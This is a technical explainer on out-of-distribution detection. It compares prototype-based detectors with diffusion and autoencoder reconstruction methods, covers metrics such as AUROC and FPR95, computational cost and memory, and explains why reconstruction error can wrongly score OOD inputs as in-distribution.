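# Prototype-based out-of-distribution detection as a cheaper alternative to reconstructing every input

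## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Detection matters because a trained model returns an answer for any input. A classifier for ten kinds of animal will sort a photograph of a car into one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chemistry, in which a model that predicts the properties of candidate drugs also returns predictions for compounds whose core structure never appeared in its training data. A detector can flag those compounds for checking before anyone plans experiments based on the predictions.

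Detectors differ in how they measure an input's unlikeness to ID data. Some reconstruct each input with a generative model and measure the reconstruction error. Others store representative ID examples, called prototypes, and measure the input's distance from the nearest one. Comparing the two approaches requires shared terms for what counts as OOD, how accurate a detector is and how much computation it needs.

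### What counts as OOD

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) could find no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if almost all of its probability lies where the reference has almost none. For example, a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because the chance of drawing a car labelled "car" from that dataset is zero.

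The definition leaves open the choice of reference, which depends on the task. *COOkeD* (2025) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality. Image benchmarks usually count only semantic shift as OOD, so a blurry dog is still ID for a classifier that knows dogs. Other applications are meant to detect covariate shift instead, and no detector can be right for both purposes. As Cai and colleagues point out, a graph of a known class from a new source is ID if the aim is to catch new classes, but OOD if the aim is to catch new sources.

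Near-OOD inputs resemble the ID data but differ in meaning, like a new species shown to an animal classifier, while far-OOD inputs are a different kind of thing, like a handwritten digit. When the ID data is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. They deleted 1,203 images from one near-OOD set because the contents overlapped with CIFAR. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they grouped the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning, so near-OOD there means harder to detect.

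Detection scores can differ greatly between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) used withheld classes from the same image collection as near-OOD and other collections as far-OOD. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one version of their detector averaged 0.98 on far-OOD and 0.78 on near-OOD, and a single average over both would hide most of that difference.

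### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a single number, the score $s(x)$, for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$ to decide whether the input is OOD. Here, higher scores mean more OOD, so the detector flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$. Some papers use the opposite convention. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), for example, accepts an input as ID when its score reaches the threshold.

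Such a detector can make two errors, flagging an ID input (a false alarm) or letting an OOD input through (a miss), and raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates a classical result that the best possible trade-off comes from scoring each input $x$ by the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, its density among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. Nobody knows $p_{\text{ood}}$ before deployment, since the inputs that cause trouble are the ones nobody foresaw. Practical detectors therefore mostly measure how poorly $x$ fits the ID data, and their builders usually set the threshold from ID data alone.

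The usual way to set the threshold $\tau$ is to score some held-out ID examples and choose the value at which 95% of them pass. *DAVIS* (2026) treats this as the field's convention. The examples must be held out because a detector that stores its training examples gives each of them a distance of zero to itself, and a threshold set on those scores would flag nearly every new input.

*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), which deals with counterfeit copies of printed security patterns, instead sets the threshold at the mean error on authentic validation samples plus one standard deviation. This rule would reject about 16% of authentic items if the errors were normally distributed, whereas a percentile sets the rejection rate without assuming a distribution. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) ranks each new score among the validation scores. With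 a suitable cut-off on the rank, the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level with a chosen probability, provided that future ID inputs resemble the validation data. This guarantee doesn't cover missed OOD inputs, because the miss rate depends on which OOD inputs appear, and ID data can't determine that.

### Ten scores worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD inputs the scores 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

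AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Counting pairs is therefore enough to compute it, and there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs here.

| OOD score | ID scores below it | Tied ID scores | Credit |
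|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 4 |
| 8 | all five | none | 5 |
| 9 | all five | none | 5 |
| 10 | all five | none | 5 |

The credits sum to 21.5, and the AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so $\tau$ = 7. The detector then accepts the OOD inputs with scores 3 and 6, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

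That figure depends on a single ID input. If its score were 5 instead of 7, the threshold would fall to 5 and FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.86 to 0.90. With thousands of test inputs, no single one matters this much, but FPR95 still depends on the highest few ID scores, while AUROC averages over the whole ranking. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, concludes that AUROC alone is not enough to choose which detector to deploy, because a deployed detector runs at one threshold. Cai and colleagues give an example from synthetic graphs, where the OOD nodes belonged to unseen classes. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.61, noticeably better than chance, but still accepted 92% of the OOD nodes at the threshold that kept 95% of the ID ones.

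Some papers define FPR95 differently. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counts ID inputs flagged as OOD. Under that convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it also flags. In the ten-score example, the threshold would have to drop below 3, which flags the ID inputs at 3, 4 and 7 and gives an FPR95 of 60%, compared with 40% under the other convention. Figures from papers with different conventions are therefore not comparable. Finding this threshold also requires a sample of OOD inputs, so this version suits benchmarks but is little help in setting up a real detector.

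### Rebuilding an input, or comparing it with stored ones

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together: an encoder that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that list. Because the list is too short to hold every detail, training on ID data pushes the networks towards using regularities that ID inputs share. *Quantum Autoencoder for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives the usual argument for using autoencoders in detection, which is that inputs without those regularities should be rebuilt with larger errors. Nothing in the training enforces this expectation.

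A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it. The model generates something new by starting from pure noise and cleaning it over many steps. A detector can rebuild a test input by adding some noise to it and having the model remove it. A model trained only on ID data tends to pull the result towards ID data. Each step generally needs a pass through the network (*Higher-order Diffusion Sampling via Chebyshev Interpolation and Gauss–Seidel Iterations*, 2026), whereas variational autoencoders, a generative relative of the autoencoder, can typically produce a sample in one pass.

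With either model, write $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt version of $x$. A basic form of the score is the reconstruction error

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 ,$$

the sum of squared differences between the input and its rebuilt version.

An embedding is the vector of features that a neural network, the encoder, computes for an input, often several hundred numbers long. A good encoder puts similar inputs close together. Raw pixels do this badly because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most pixel values but not what the photograph shows. Many detectors scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so the nearest stored vector is also the one at the smallest angle, and scoring by distance or by cosine similarity gives the same ranking.

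A prototype is a stored item that stands for many ID examples. It may be an embedding, such as the average embedding of one class, or a whole object, such as a molecule's graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Prototype Fusion* builds class prototypes from a small labelled set of ID examples without retraining the network. Other methods cluster the training data or select examples from it. A detector can also store the embedding of every training example instead of summarising them. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) does this and can score a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest stored embedding.

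Let $\varphi$ be the encoder, $P$ the prototype bank and $d$ a distance. The prototype score is

$$s_{\text{proto}}(x) = \min_{p \in P} \, d(\varphi(x), p) ,$$

the distance from the input to the nearest prototype. If the prototypes are whole objects, $d$ can compare $x$ with them directly and the encoder may drop out.

### Build time, test time and memory

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ depends on $x$, so the generative model has to produce it afresh for every input. The bank $P$ does not depend on $x$, and its builder can finish it before the first test input arrives. This makes it necessary to keep two costs apart: build time, the work done once before deployment, and test time, the work repeated for every input. Training an autoencoder or a diffusion model is build time too. Over $N$ inputs the total is

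$$T_{\text{build}} + N \, t_{\text{test}} ,$$

and the larger $N$ gets, the less the build matters.

*LUMIN* (2026), a detector of industrial defects with an optional prototype bank, takes 190 seconds to build its first bank from 3,629 images. A pass over the images takes 175 of those seconds and never needs repeating, so a later rebuild takes 15 seconds. Scoring an image with a small bank takes about 77 milliseconds, so the first build takes about as long as scoring 2,500 images. *LUMIN* also reduces work at test time by scaling all stored prototypes to length 1 when it builds the bank. It can then compare an image's features with the whole bank in a single matrix multiplication.

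Test time can be measured as latency, the time a detector takes to return a result for a single input, or as throughput, the number of inputs it handles per second when they arrive in batches. The two can rank methods differently because a graphics processor (GPU) works on many things in parallel, and a single input may leave much of it idle. *EfficientAD* (2023), a study of fast defect detection, timed ten detectors on the same GPU, one image at a time for latency and in batches of 16 for throughput. The detector GCAD had slightly lower latency than SimpleNet, at 11 milliseconds per image compared with 12, but in batches SimpleNet processed 194 images per second and GCAD only 121. Low latency matters on a production line that must eject a faulty part at once, while high throughput matters for an overnight screen of a million molecules. In *PulseBound* (2026), encoders for heartbeat recordings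 also ranked differently by latency on single inputs than by throughput in batches of 64.

The usual unit of computation for diffusion detectors is the function evaluation (NFE), one pass through the generative network. NFE predicts running time well when the network stays much the same. Abdi and colleagues timed a detector with 5 evaluations at 55 milliseconds and one with 100 at 940, about 10 milliseconds per evaluation in both cases. NFE is less useful for comparing different families of detectors, because a prototype detector without a generative network has an NFE of zero but still has to run its encoder and search its bank. Counting arithmetic operations can also mislead, since some operations run in parallel far more easily than others. In the *EfficientAD* timings, one detector did 22 times as much arithmetic as another but took only about 40% longer.

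Memory covers the network's weights, the bank if there is one, and the working space for a computation. Reducing it can make a detector slower. *Efficient Visual Anomaly Detection at the Edge* (2026) compared two versions of PatchCore, a defect detector that stores embeddings of image patches, both adapted to small devices. Compressing the bank cut the extra memory from 6.1 megabytes to 0.54, but raised the time per image from 30 milliseconds to 130, because the detector had to unpack stored vectors during the search. Published memory figures for such detectors can also be incomplete. *EfficientAD* lists PatchCore at 637 megabytes "+ kNN" because it could not measure the memory used by the nearest-neighbour search (kNN) through the bank.

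## Why is it slow to reconstruct every test input?

Reconstruction with a diffusion model is slow because scoring one input can take hundreds or thousands of passes through a large neural network, and none of that computation can be reused for the next input. The number of passes depends on how many denoising steps each reconstruction takes and how many reconstructions the detector makes of each input. Two early detectors, DDPM-OOD and LMD, show how quickly the total grows.

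### Adding noise and removing it again

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) introduced the detector that later papers call DDPM-OOD. It uses a diffusion model trained on in-distribution images with 1,000 noise levels. Level 0 is the clean image, and level 1,000 is almost pure noise.

For a test image $x_0$, the detector picks a level $t$ and mixes the image with random noise $\varepsilon$:

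$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon .$$

The fixed number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 at low levels to nearly 0 at level 1,000, so higher levels keep less of the image. Adding the noise takes little compute because the formula reaches any level directly, without using the network.

Removing the noise is the slow part. The network estimates the noise in $x_t$, and the detector uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$. The detector repeats this down to level 0, so starting from level $t$ takes $t$ passes through the network. The network could estimate the clean image in a single pass, but a very noisy input is compatible with many clean images, and the estimate is roughly their average, which looks blurred. Removing the noise in small steps produces one sharp image instead.

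The detector then compares the reconstruction with the original using the mean squared difference between their pixels and a second measure, LPIPS. LPIPS runs both images through a separate pretrained network and measures the distance between the resulting features. It agrees well with human judgements of how similar two images look.

A single reconstruction is rarely enough, because how much of the input survives depends on the noise level. The model can restore even an OOD image almost perfectly after a little noise, but after too much it produces a new image that has little to do with the input, even when the input is ID. Graham and colleagues show this with a model trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Its reconstructions of ID images still resembled the originals after noising to level 500 or 600, while its reconstructions of OOD images began to look different after level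 100 and bore almost no resemblance by level 400. The useful range varies between datasets, so the detector reconstructs each input from 100 starting levels, spaced evenly from 10 to 1,000.

This gives 100 reconstructions and, with two comparisons for each, 200 measurements. The measurements are on different scales because a reconstruction from level 900 always differs more from its original than one from level 50. The detector therefore standardises each measurement by subtracting its mean over ID validation images and dividing by its standard deviation. The OOD score is the average of the 200 standardised values, and a higher score means the input is more OOD.

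The number of passes follows from the starting levels:

$$10 + 20 + 30 + \dots + 1000 = 50{,}500 .$$

Graham and colleagues cut this tenfold with a faster sampler, which takes larger steps and gets from pure noise to a clean image in 100 passes instead of 1,000. Reconstructing from all 100 starting points then takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 passes. Keeping only every fourth starting point reduced this to 25 reconstructions and 1,225 passes, and lowered AUROC by an average of only 0.006. With 13 reconstructions and 637 passes, the average loss was 0.015. With fewer reconstructions, accuracy began to drop substantially.

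Some of the repetition is wasteful, but a single reconstruction at one fixed level was clearly worse. Across 15 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, a detector that reconstructs from level 250 alone had an average rank of 4.2 among nine methods, compared with 1.9 for the version with 100 reconstructions.

### Hiding part of the image instead

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, remove information by masking part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Their detector, LMD ("Lift, Map, Detect"), divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hides alternating patches in a checkerboard pattern. A diffusion model trained on ID data then inpaints, or fills in, the hidden half. A model trained only on faces should fill the gaps in a face convincingly, but it tends to leave visible flaws in a picture of a fire hydrant.

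The filling-in starts from pure noise at level 1,000. At each step, the network denoises the whole picture by one level. The detector then overwrites the visible patches with those from the original, noised to the same level, so that the hidden patches and their surroundings become clear at the same rate. Repeating this down to level 0 takes 1,000 passes through the network. The detector then uses LPIPS to measure the distance between the finished picture and the original.

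Because the process starts from random noise, it occasionally reconstructs an ID image badly or an OOD image well. LMD therefore makes ten attempts per image, swaps the hidden and visible patches each time, and takes the median distance as the OOD score. At 1,000 passes per attempt, each image requires 10,000 passes.

The choice of ten attempts has some support, since AUROC on two pairs of datasets rose quickly over the first few attempts and levelled off at around ten. Easier tasks may need fewer. A single attempt per image was enough to tell faces from general photographs with an AUROC of 0.991, though the test used only 100 images from each collection. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the masks with noise at level 500, again with ten attempts. This halved the number of passes but lowered AUROC from 0.992 to 0.976 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. They acknowledge that LMD is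 hard to use in real time, and point to samplers that need only 10 to 20 steps. With those samplers, ten attempts would take 100 to 200 passes in total, though accuracy might fall.

### What an autoencoder does in one pass

An autoencoder reconstructs an input in one pass through its encoder and decoder. An ordinary autoencoder adds no random noise, so running it again on the same input would give the same reconstruction.

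The drawback of a plain autoencoder is that its builder has to choose the amount of compression before training. If the compressed list is too short, the autoencoder rebuilds even ID inputs badly, and if the list is too long, it rebuilds OOD inputs accurately too. Graham and colleagues varied the size and found no setting that worked well for every pair of datasets. The plain autoencoder averaged 6.5 in the ranking above. In a diffusion detector, the noise level plays the same role as the amount of compression, and it can change from one reconstruction to the next without retraining. That flexibility requires the extra passes.

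A detector whose model needs only one pass can still be slow if its score takes more work to compute. Likelihood regret, a method for variational autoencoders, adjusts the model to fit each test image and measures how much the fit improves. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists a variational autoencoder detector of this kind at 0.7 images per second with CIFAR-10 as ID data, slower than the diffusion detector in the same comparison. The variational autoencoder detector processed 18.7 images per second with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

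### Measured times

In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) timed six diffusion-based detectors on one A100, a data-centre GPU, processing one image at a time. LMD and DDPM-OOD rebuild the input over many steps. EigenScore, DiffPath, GEPC and DUO take other measurements from a diffusion model, and DUO combines one such measurement with a reconstruction error. The first two columns of figures below are the published measurements, and the other two are calculated from them.

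| Detector | Function evaluations per image | Seconds per image | Milliseconds per evaluation | Time for one million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 19.1 | 6 years |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 1.4 | 110 days |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 10.3 | 42 days |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 29.0 | 3.4 days |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 3.2 days |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 9.4 | 1.7 days |

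At 3.62 seconds per input, DDPM-OOD would take about 41.9 days to process one million test inputs. LMD, at 190.85 seconds per input, would take about 2,209 days.

The DDPM-OOD entry is a light version with 350 evaluations, fewer than any configuration counted earlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), which introduced DiffPath, also reports 350 evaluations for its own re-implementation. At 10.3 milliseconds per evaluation, the version with 5,050 evaluations would take about 52 seconds per image, or about 20 months for a million images.

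The number of evaluations alone doesn't reliably predict running time, because the time per evaluation varies about twentyfold. DUO makes almost 20 times as many evaluations as DiffPath but takes about the same time. Javid and colleagues explain that DUO's evaluations are largely independent, so the GPU can run many at once, whereas each step in DiffPath starts from the result of the previous one.

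EigenScore's low time per evaluation may have a similar cause. The method measures how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. *EigenScore* (2025) describes one setting with five noise levels, 20 random noise draws at each level, three directions of change and two passes per direction. That makes 5 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 600 passes per round, and the calculation takes several rounds. The 20 draws don't depend on each other, but each round needs the results of the one before.

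### Which passes can run at the same time

The same distinction applies to DDPM-OOD. As Graham and colleagues note, the steps within one reconstruction have to run in order, but reconstructions from different starting levels can run in parallel. In the version with 5,050 passes, the longest reconstruction has 100 steps. A GPU with room for 100 noisy copies of the image could process them together, cutting the wait from 5,050 passes to 100. If each of those larger passes still took 10 milliseconds, computing the score would take about one second instead of 52. This is a best case, since a pass over 100 copies usually takes longer than a pass over one.

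LMD gains less from running its ten attempts in parallel, because each attempt still has 1,000 steps that must run in sequence. Even if ten attempts took no longer than one, the measured time would only fall from 191 seconds to about 19. For a detector that must respond quickly, cutting the number of steps therefore helps more than cutting the number of attempts.

Running passes in parallel saves time only by using GPU capacity that would otherwise be idle. The total amount of computation stays the same, so if other images already keep the GPU busy, making ten reconstructions of each image takes about ten times as long as making one.

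### One million inputs in batches

The estimates of 42 days and six years above assume that the GPU processes one image at a time. For small images, batching greatly reduces the time.

Yang and colleagues measured DDPM-OOD at 11.4 images per second with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. At that rate, a million images take just over 24 hours. The measured rate is about 41 times as fast as the single-image timing. Batching probably explains most of the difference, but hardware and the number of denoising steps may also contribute.

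A day is acceptable for many one-off jobs, so the single-image figures exaggerate the problem for anyone with a large backlog. But batching also speeds up the fast detectors, so DDPM-OOD remains slower. In the same comparison, an autoencoder that reconstructs image features instead of pixels processed 1,224 images per second, roughly 107 times as fast as DDPM-OOD. At that rate, a million images would take under 14 minutes.

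Batching does not improve latency, though. Graham and colleagues suggest that their detector might suit medical imaging, where a warning within minutes can be acceptable, but would suit self-driving cars less well because they need predictions in real time. More GPUs would clear a backlog faster, and 42 of them could do 42 days of single-GPU work in one day, but the total GPU time would stay the same.

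### What has to stay in memory

A reconstruction detector runs its generative model on every input, so the model's weights must stay loaded throughout testing. At four bytes per weight, a network with 100 million weights takes up 400 megabytes, however many images it processes. A detector that uses LPIPS also keeps the comparison network loaded. The classifier or other model that the detector protects needs additional memory.

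The network also needs memory for its activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes on. The first layer of Graham and colleagues' network has 256 channels, meaning that it computes 256 values at every position in the image. This layer's output is about 262,000 values, or 1 megabyte, for a 32 × 32 image and 17 megabytes for a 128 × 128 image. For a batch of 64 of the larger images, it takes up more than a gigabyte. The network has many layers, and it can discard some results as soon as the next layer has used them. But the U-Net design common in diffusion models also passes early results to later layers, so those must be kept longer.

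Extra denoising steps take time but almost no extra memory, because each step can reuse the previous step's memory. The same is true of extra reconstructions run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but uses more memory, because each reconstruction needs its own activations. Doubling each quantity has roughly the following effects.

| Doubled quantity | Total computation | Wait for one result | Working memory |
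|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per reconstruction | doubles | doubles | about the same |
| Reconstructions, one after another | doubles | doubles | about the same |
| Reconstructions, side by side | doubles | can stay about the same if the GPU has room | doubles |
| Image width and height | at least quadruples | up to four times as long, or more | at least quadruples |

Some detectors need gradients, which describe how the network's output changes with its input. Computing a gradient means going back through the layers after the forward pass. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, an exact version of its score would double the computation needed for testing and use far more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the entire forward pass. The paper's method, DiffPath, avoids this by estimating the change from the difference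 between two successive steps, which it has already computed.

The computation needed to reconstruct an image can grow faster than its number of pixels. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many positions, so ordinary layers need about four times as much computation. Many diffusion networks also contain attention layers, which compare every position with every other and so have 16 times as many pairs to compare. Yang and colleagues avoid much of this growth by running the diffusion model on a list of 720 features instead of on the pixels. The list is the same length for any image size, although the encoder that produces it still has to process the whole image.

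Larger images may also need more denoising steps. Graham and colleagues found that, for small images, reconstructions from high noise levels added little, so a detector with limited compute could skip them and avoid its longest denoising chains. Their results on medical images suggest that the highest useful noise level rises with image size. The long chains would then be harder to skip for large images, where each pass already takes more compute.

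## When does reconstruction error give the wrong answer?

Reconstruction error gives the wrong answer when OOD inputs are easier to rebuild than ID inputs, and nothing in the training prevents this. Graham and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder to compare with their diffusion detector. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.994 with SVHN's house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10's photographs as OOD. When they swapped the two datasets, it fell to 0.032, meaning that a random OOD input had a larger error than a random ID input only about 3% of the time. They attribute this to the simpler textures of house numbers, which an autoencoder can rebuild accurately even if it has only seen photographs.

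Reversing the score would fix the second case and ruin the first. A builder who has only ID data can't tell which case applies.

### The autoencoder's bottleneck

An autoencoder compresses its input into a list of numbers called the bottleneck, and detection suffers if this list is too short or too long. Denouden, Salay and colleagues measured this in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They trained each autoencoder on one digit, treated the other nine as OOD, and varied the bottleneck from 2 numbers to 798, about as many as the image has pixels.

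| Numbers in the bottleneck | AUROC with digit 2 as ID | AUROC with digit 1 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.999 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.998 |

For digit 2, a bottleneck of four numbers worked best, and accuracy fell as larger bottlenecks made it easier for the network to copy its input. For digit 1, bottleneck size hardly mattered, probably because almost every other digit has a more complicated shape. The best size ranged from 2 numbers for digit 5 to 16 for digit 4, and finding it required OOD examples.

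The same trade-off appears in recent detectors. Zhang, Feng and Yang (2026), in *Capacity-equilibrium reconstruction for multi-class anomaly detection in image-based inspection*, found that a deeper decoder rebuilds both normal and defective products better, so the two effects tend to cancel. They track the gap $\Delta$, the mean error on abnormal images minus the mean error on normal ones. If both groups of errors follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

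$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, no gap gives 0.5, and a gap of minus one gives 0.24.

Another approach is to limit directly how much information reaches the decoder. In *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026) squash each of the decoder's inputs into the range 0 to 1 and add noise, which caps the total number of bits. When they trained on uncorrupted images, mean AUROC over seven medical datasets was 0.805 with the cap and 0.590 without it. The best cap still differed between datasets, although results changed little near the best value.

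However, a loose bottleneck doesn't always lead to copying. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) reports that, on chest X-rays, errors stopped falling once the bottleneck exceeded 512 numbers. Abnormal X-rays still had larger errors than normal ones, which the paper attributes to the limited capacity of the network itself.

### Accurate reconstructions far from the ID data

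Even with a very tight bottleneck, an autoencoder can fail to flag some OOD inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data with zero error.

For example, suppose the training points lie close to the line y = x, between (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the autoencoder compresses the two coordinates into one number. The best linear solution stores how far along the line a point lies, so it rebuilds (1000, 1000) exactly, though no training point is near it. An in-distribution point at (5, 6), slightly off the line, is rebuilt as (5.5, 5.5), with a squared error of 0.5.

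Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in a nonlinear network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a bottleneck of only two numbers. They searched for bottleneck values that the decoder would turn into an image the network could reconstruct well. One such image resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the smallest error on any training image was 8.47. Because they constructed the image deliberately, it doesn't show how often ordinary OOD inputs escape detection. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next.

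*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) had already set out two conditions for trusting reconstruction error. The decoder must be able to rebuild ID inputs from their compressed versions, and the test input's compressed version must lie among those of ID inputs. When both hold, the decoder produces something like ID data, so an OOD input should differ from its reconstruction. The point (1000, 1000) violates the second condition. An all-black image can also violate it, and a network without constant offsets turns that image into zeros at every layer and so rebuilds it perfectly.

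Denouden and colleagues dealt with such inputs by adding a second measurement, the distance from the compressed input to the average compressed training example, scaled by the spread of the training examples. For digit 2 with 64 numbers in the bottleneck, this raised AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937. But for digit 5 with two numbers in the bottleneck, AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802.

### Why the order can reverse in a diffusion model

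A diffusion model has no fixed bottleneck, but its reconstruction errors can still be smaller on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones. Javid and colleagues show that this can happen even with a perfectly trained model. Their analysis covers reconstruction in a single pass at a fixed noise level.

Let $z$ be the input $x$ with noise added. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error outputs the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $z$, weighted by their probability. Write $D_{\text{id}}(z)$ for this average over ID data and $D_{\text{ood}}(z)$ for the average over OOD data. The detector has only $D_{\text{id}}$, but $D_{\text{ood}}$ is useful for analysing its error on an OOD input:

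$$x - D_{\text{id}}(z) = \big[x - D_{\text{ood}}(z)\big] + \big[D_{\text{ood}}(z) - D_{\text{id}}(z)\big].$$

Squaring this produces a cross term, which vanishes on average. For any given $z$, the OOD inputs that could have produced it average to $D_{\text{ood}}(z)$, so $x - D_{\text{ood}}(z)$ averages to zero. Subtracting the mean error on ID inputs from what remains gives the gap between OOD and ID errors:

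$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}\lVert x - D_{\text{ood}}(z)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{id}}\lVert x - D_{\text{id}}(z)\rVert^2}_{B} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}\lVert D_{\text{ood}}(z) - D_{\text{id}}(z)\rVert^2}_{M}.$$

The difficulty term $B$ measures how much harder OOD data is to denoise than ID data when each has its own ideal denoiser, so it is negative if OOD data is easier. The mismatch term $M$ is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD inputs, and it can't be negative because it is an average of squares. The order therefore reverses exactly when $-B > M$, which means OOD data is easier to denoise by a margin larger than the mismatch error.

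Suppose the ID inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the OOD inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal ID denoiser multiplies the noisy value by 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.5. The ideal OOD denoiser multiplies it by 0.2 and has an error of 0.2, so $B = 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. The noisy OOD values have variance 1.25, so $M = (0.5 - 0.2)^2 \times 1.25 = 0.1125$. The gap is $B + M = -0.1875$, so the detector wrongly gives OOD inputs a lower error than ID inputs on average.

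Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, using a denoiser trained on SVHN to approximate $D_{\text{ood}}$. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage from being easier, so the house numbers had smaller errors than the photographs. These were the two most strongly reversed pairs in their benchmark, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how common reversals are.

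### Two sheets and the space between them

In the small case above, the OOD values fall among the ID values, so calling them OOD might seem unfair. Javid and colleagues also give an example without that overlap, in which ID data lies on two parallel sheets and OOD data lies on the plane midway between them. Position along the sheets has the same distribution for ID and OOD data and contributes equally to their reconstruction errors, so only position across the gap can make those errors differ.

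In one dimension, then, ID inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and every OOD input is 0. After adding normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal ID denoiser outputs

$$D_{\text{id}}(z) = \tanh(z/\sigma^2),$$

which always lies between −1 and +1.

With $\sigma = 2$ and a noisy value of $z = 1$, both ID values could easily have produced $z$, so the denoiser outputs a value between them, $\tanh(0.25) \approx 0.24$. The squared error is about 0.57 if the original was the ID value +1, but only 0.06 if it was the OOD value 0. With lighter noise, $\sigma = 0.5$, an ID input that produced $z = 1$ was almost certainly +1, so the denoiser outputs 0.999.

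Averaging over the noise gives these mean squared errors:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Error on ID inputs | Error on OOD inputs | Rebuilt better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | OOD |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | OOD |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | OOD, narrowly |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | ID |

The ideal OOD denoiser always outputs 0 and makes no error here, so the difficulty term is minus the ID error and the mismatch term equals the OOD error. The gap approaches −1 as the noise grows, because the ID denoiser outputs nearly 0 for everything, and +1 as the noise shrinks, because it moves every input to one of the sheets.

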